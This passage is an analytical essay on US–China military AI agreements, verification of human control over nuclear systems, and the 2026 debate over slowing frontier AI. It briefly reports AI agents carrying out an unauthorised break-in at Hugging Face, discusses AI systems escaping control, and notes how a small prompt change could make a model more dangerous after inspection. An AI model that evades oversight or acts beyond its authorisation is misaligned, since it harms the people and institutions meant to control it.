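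Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

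The differences in wording could matter. An officer who receives a message after a drone has chosen its target is arguably "involved" but does not control the attack. On a strict reading, Bessent's version would also rule out some weapons that American policy allows, such as fully autonomous ones. Bessent was probably speaking loosely, though the United States may have conceded much more than it has acknowledged.

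| Promise | Who made it | What it rules out | Is it written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear commitment, 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Leaving people out of critical steps in informing or executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in a joint paper |
| Political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, but not China or Russia | Using military AI outside a human chain of command | Yes |
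| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons | In summaries of the meeting |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | Nothing | In the American summary |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | United States and China | Possibly, military decisions that involve no humans | Only a general phrase about human control |

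No outside body checks whether these promises are kept. None of them is a no-first-use pledge, since a president could personally order a surprise nuclear attack without breaking any of them. A government that let a machine retaliate after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders would break the Biden–Xi statement but could still keep a no-first-use pledge. Rules on human control are closer to no-escalation commitments.

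Even with automatic retaliation, people can disagree about what human control means. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to send launch orders if a nuclear attack destroyed the country's leadership. By most accounts, leaders had to activate it in advance, and a few officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. A government could claim that such a system was under human control, even if those officers had only minutes to decide and relied entirely on its sensor data.

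### Why Lonergan calls these steps confidence-building

Lonergan regards the dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals less secretive and helping them communicate. She argues that they are not arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development, change the balance of power or give anyone a way to verify or enforce a promise.

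Lonergan looks to the Cold War for evidence of what such measures can achieve. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a hotline the following year. In 1967 Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during its war with Egypt and other Arab states. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were not joining the war.

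The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar promise could cover an AI agent that entered a warning network without orders.

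In 1972 the US and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and their officers met regularly to discuss violations. From 1988, centres in Washington and Moscow exchanged routine notices about missile launches and other activities. This regular contact gave officials practice using the system before a crisis. The measures lasted through periods of severe hostility, though they did not end the arms race. They probably lasted because neither side had to give up a weapon it wanted.

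However, governments often hide embarrassing accidents. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Sweden had detected the radiation.

China's record with hotlines is also discouraging. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials avoid communicating until top leaders agree on a response, which may take days. An automated cyber exchange could be over long before then.

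One remedy would be to let duty officers send a few prepared messages without asking their leaders. They could confirm that they had received a warning, or say that an AI operation was unauthorised or under investigation. Such a message might persuade the other side to wait, even though it would not prove that what it said was true. The two governments would also have to decide who should answer. China's foreign ministry handles AI through its arms-control department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility.

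### Proposals to go further

Sisson and Jiang each proposed stricter limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September summit. Both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents.

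Sisson's rule would still let a general order such a cyberattack. It would prevent some accidents but protect less than the cyber no-first-use pledge described earlier, which would forbid a first attack whoever ordered it. Jiang's protections for infrastructure might come closer to that pledge if they also covered attacks that people ordered.

Jiang also wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" the same way, so that they cannot use identical words to justify different levels of automation. A useful definition might specify what information a person must see, how long they must have to consider it and whether they can refuse. The Shenzhen understanding shows why such a definition is needed, since its public descriptions specify none of these things. Neither government has publicly endorsed either author's proposals.

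Preventing every accident is unlikely, so Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, an earlier paper from the same dialogue, distinguishes governance from preparedness. Governance would make military crises involving AI less likely, for example by prohibiting some behaviour, while preparedness would limit the harm if one happened anyway. Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely different crises are, which makes it hard to decide where to begin. Xiao replies in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that confidence-building also has to overcome the security dilemma. A country that suspects its rival's motives may see a request for information about its AI as an attempt to find weaknesses.

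Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is looking for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that both Beijing and different American governments might accept. It argues that traditional nuclear arms control is in trouble because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and the two-sided model may not suit a world with China as a third major nuclear power. Concern about AI has created new interest in cooperation, which might also help reduce nuclear risks.

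Perry World House considers two common objections to AI agreements overstated. The first is that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. But armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement could remain useful for longer than the pace of new models suggests. The second is that private companies develop most AI. This can help, because companies' testing standards are partly public and governments can refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

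The argument about slow adoption is more convincing for nuclear forces than for the rest of the military. The Pentagon found a new AI supplier within a day of blacklisting Anthropic, but it is likely to be more careful with the systems that control nuclear weapons. Even there, officials could adopt a new tool for analysing intelligence without changing missile launch procedures. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that the United States and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne.

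### Could anyone verify limits on AI in nuclear systems?

Fujimoto and Benz argue that no arms-control agreement could realistically be enforced if armed forces used today's language models. Nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Some of Fujimoto and Benz's evidence comes from the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, which used models that are now obsolete. The newer studies still support the concern, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

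In their experiment, Elbaum and Panter made a model much less aggressive by adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions, so a similarly small change could probably make a model more dangerous after an inspection. Nuclear powers would also refuse to let a rival examine their command networks closely, because the rival could learn how to disable those networks.

Governments could still exchange less sensitive information. CNAS (2026) recommends talks between technical experts about what human control means in practice and how each country could distinguish an accident from an intended use of AI. Each side could describe which decisions require a person, how it tests new software and what its officers do when two warning systems give conflicting results. A rival could not confirm all of this, but it could notice if the description contradicted published doctrine, military exercises or its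 own intelligence.

How much verification matters depends on what the promise covers. Leaders already have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so a promise to keep the launch decision in human hands could last without inspections. They have more to gain from using AI to detect an attack sooner or plan a faster response, so a promise to limit those uses would be harder to trust. This is especially true in a crisis, when each side would fear that the other had already stopped waiting for its officers to decide.

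## Should the leading power hold back first?

The United States and China have exchanged promises about AI, but none of them limits what the stronger country may do with its lead. The United States is ahead, so it could adopt such a limit on its own. A leading state could do this in two ways, which writers often confuse. It could keep building its lead and promise not to use it against its rivals, as Patell and Guest recommend. Or it could slow down, so that its lead never becomes overwhelming or its developers have more time to make AI safe.

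A state can slow AI development to prevent accidents without promising not to attack its rivals. It can also make that promise without slowing down, but the promise does nothing to prevent accidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the rate at which their models improve. Yet in an earlier essay he hoped that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. A slowdown meant to prevent accidents does little to calm that worry.

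### How large is the American lead?

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best American ones, and six months is a reasonable estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

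These figures compare only released models. American laboratories also have stronger unreleased ones, so the gap between the best systems in each country may be wider. It might widen further if American companies prevented others from distilling their models.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lead in months stays the same. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. At the pace the AI Security Institute measured in February, six months of progress lets a model complete hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long. At twice that pace, six months of progress would let it complete tasks almost six times as long.

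Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that the lead in AI should not be treated as a single number. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. By some counts, the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, but China makes far more drones. A better model matters militarily only if it gives one side an ability that the other cannot counter, and a state still needs factories, minerals and trained soldiers to turn that ability into weapons.

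### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear weapons limit what a state could gain from even a large lead in AI. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers at about the same time, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot down whatever they fired. Each task involves physical obstacles that better software does not remove, and the rival would adapt. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, the leader in AI could grow rich and win smaller wars, but it could not dictate terms to a nuclear power.

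The defender has the advantage when an attacker must destroy every launcher. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each launcher.

However, the attempts may not be independent, because a cyberattack on the network that carries launch orders could stop all 100 launchers at once. Rendall and colleagues describe other worries, including that AI might find submarines or design an impenetrable missile defence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017, before today's AI, that better sensors and more accurate missiles had already made nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. A defender can counter only the methods it knows about, and it might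 not know what to hide from if its rival's AI were several generations ahead.

Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power very suddenly and defeated nuclear deterrence. If the increase were gradual, other states could build similar systems and stay roughly level. A six-month gap between steadily improving models does not meet these conditions, so Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view fits the present better. Their view would be less convincing if AI began to do nearly all AI research and made decades of ordinary progress in a few months.

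How much the leader gives up by promising not to disarm its rival depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive. If it would, the leader gives up almost nothing, because it could not disarm the rival anyway. If deterrence would fail, the leader gives up an enormous gain, and the rival has good reason to doubt the promise. The promise is probably most useful while neither government is sure whether deterrence would survive.

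### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The nearest precedent for a large technological lead is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them after Japan surrendered, though relations with Moscow collapsed. Some Americans wanted to act before the monopoly ended. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make such weapons.

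When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman supplied the city by air. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Truman regarded the atomic bomb as different from other weapons because it killed so many civilians, and he kept it under civilian control.

The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. The United States had about 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and a large team needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that a plan to drop 133 bombs on Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. American leaders also did not know how soon their advantage would end. Their intelligence agencies thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was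 1953.

Truman's restraint applied only to using the bomb, and the United States went on making and testing more. In 1946 it offered to give them up under the Baruch Plan, but only after an international agency had taken control of nuclear materials everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first, and the talks failed. American restraint also did not slow the Soviet programme, which Stalin had greatly expanded within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima.

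The episode is good evidence that a leading democracy will not always exploit its advantage, even against a hostile rival. But it is only one case, and the United States never had the chance to disarm the Soviet Union quickly and at little risk. A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI would be much more tempted to use it.

### Would a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would then be self-defeating, because the winner would have to overcome three dangers.

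An American project to build superintelligence could provoke a war. A rival that understood what superintelligence could do would see the project as a threat to its existence and might launch a preventive attack. It might not attack if it failed to grasp the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that governments do grasp them. It might not know about the project, but something so large would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win the race itself, in which case an American victory is far from certain.

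If the project survived, the United States might lose control of the resulting AI. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also endanger the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is when it would be hardest to control. A race would also push developers to finish before they had adequate safeguards.

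Even an obedient superintelligence could end the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever commanded it would have unprecedented power over Americans as well as foreigners, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that the usual checks and balances could contain that power. A race increases this danger because it rewards speed and secrecy, which prevent public debate.

If the United States had an 80% chance of getting past each of the three dangers, it would have only a 51% chance of getting past them all.

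This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to strengthen countries gradually can reject the argument and still want to stay ahead, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general lead in technology. Their argument also does not show that the United States should stop alone. If China carried on, an American halt would not protect Americans from a Chinese system that escaped control. They recommend mutual restraint with verification.

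### The case for going first

If the leader holds back, its rival could have less reason to attack or to race recklessly. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they believed that American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming American lead could look to them "like a closing window". If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet bent on reaching superintelligence first, early restraint might prevent a race from starting. But restraint calms a rival only if the rival believes it is real, and Chinese officials interpreted even a proposal to slow American AI as hostile.

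A leader also risks less by waiting. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leading state was willing to pause at a much lower level of danger than the laggard. A leader may also be able to set a standard that others follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this happens among companies. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. Governments do not compete for staff and customers in this way. A leader's friends may copy its restraint while its rivals refuse, as happened with the moratorium on anti-satellite tests.

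Amodei's main reason for slowing down is to allow more time for safety research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI might deceive people or escape control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

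The United States probably cannot gain a year or two by slowing down on its own. According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If that lead is about six months, the United States would have to widen it, for example by keeping more chips from China, or persuade China to slow down too.

The remaining argument for restraint is that a promise not to abuse the American lead could keep the coalition of allies together. The lead depends on these allies, since the machines that make the most advanced chips come from the Netherlands and most of the chips themselves come from Taiwan. An ally that feared American domination might withhold its help or try to build its own advanced AI. Still, allies have lived with great American power for decades, and those that feel threatened by China or Russia may care more about American strength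 than about such a promise.

### The case against

Critics expect rivals to benefit from the leader's restraint and continue their own work. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defends President Donald Trump's instincts on the subject. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the critics' fear is reasonable. The best reply is that a state can reverse a slowdown. If the United States watched China closely, it could speed up again if China did not slow down too. In the meantime, Chinese companies would have fewer new American ideas and models to learn from. This approach works against steady Chinese progress, but it would not help much against a sudden breakthrough that American spies missed.

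A lead of a few months could also disappear through bad luck or a single clever idea. Defenders of a slowdown can answer that the American advantage in computing power is more durable than the advantage in models, so the United States could catch up if it fell behind. That durability depends on export controls, which have gaps. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei has asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China.

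If the United States held back first, its allies might doubt that it would still protect them. That concern was the main reason President Barack Obama did not make a nuclear no-first-use pledge. A promise not to threaten China's survival would leave the United States free to use AI in defending Japan or Taiwan. Allies would have more reason to object to a general slowdown, which could leave American forces weaker in such a war.

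The next government could abandon either a slowdown or a promise not to use the lead. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. A law would last longer, though the American promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons has survived a change of president without one. If a new president ends a slowdown, the United States has lost some time, but if a new president breaks a promise not to use the lead, China may lose its independence. The possibility of a reversal therefore gives China a strong reason not to rely on that promise, but gives the United States only a weak reason not to make it.

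Finally, a president's promise does not bind private companies or other countries. Congress could bind American companies by law, and only a few of them can build the most advanced models. A promise not to attack rivals depends less on companies, because they don't command armed forces, though their systems could still do harm on their own. Other countries could exploit an American slowdown, but for now they would need chips that the United States and its allies largely control. That control will weaken if developers learn to build powerful models with fewer chips.

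### The dispute over pacing in 2026

The argument became urgent for AI companies in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

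On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and that of OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the statement asks for ways to coordinate in future, not for a change of pace now. It also does not ask the United States to act alone.

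Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and over nine hours that day the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The first step was the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

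In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the legislation would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold.

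Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. His plan would therefore restrain both the United States and China. This makes a slowdown less risky for the United States, but it weakens any claim that the purpose is to reassure China.

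David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, attacked the plan on different grounds. In September he told the companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replacing product liability with an approval process, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He later called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026).

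Sacks is right to be suspicious of rules that large companies propose, since they can keep out smaller competitors. But rivals that agree to limit their products may break antitrust law, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei accepts that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but he denies that liability is enough. It is hard to see how a lawsuit could compensate anyone for a loss of control over superintelligence.

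The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In September 2026 Trump wrote that the United States was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He met technology leaders at the White House on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed a voluntary accord, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

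China also wants to lead. In a 2017 plan, its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In public, its officials speak more about cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI and warned against letting the technology become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Beijing rejected Amodei's September plan. According to Stan, the Chinese commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate eventually while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. The ministry treated one executive's essay as government policy, but Xiang identified a real tension in the plan. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*,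 argue that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to obtain a mutual slowdown by threatening to throttle trade, which is closer to bargaining than to holding back first.

### What would the United States give up?

The table compares the two proposals, assuming that China does not respond to either.

| | Promise not to use the lead against rivals | Slow down |
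|---|---|---|
| What the United States keeps | Its lead, economic growth and the means to defend itself and its allies | The freedom to use whatever it builds |
| What it gives up | Threats to a rival's survival | Part of its lead |
| How the cost changes over time | It rises if a decisive strategic advantage comes within reach | It rises with every month of delay |
| What it can recover by changing its mind | Almost everything | Its pace, but not the lost time |

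A government that does not want to dominate other countries gives up little by promising not to use its lead. The main drawback is that the United States might one day want to threaten a rival that was about to lose control of its own AI. The promise could make an exception for that case, but rivals would worry about who decided when it applied, as they would under MAIM.

A slowdown would give up more of the lead, and how much depends on its design. Suppose companies had to observe Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait twice a year. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length, the United States would lose four to six months a year, about its whole lead. But researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. If each wait therefore delayed progress by only a quarter of its length, the United States would lose 30 to 45 days a year, and a six-month lead would last four to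 six years.
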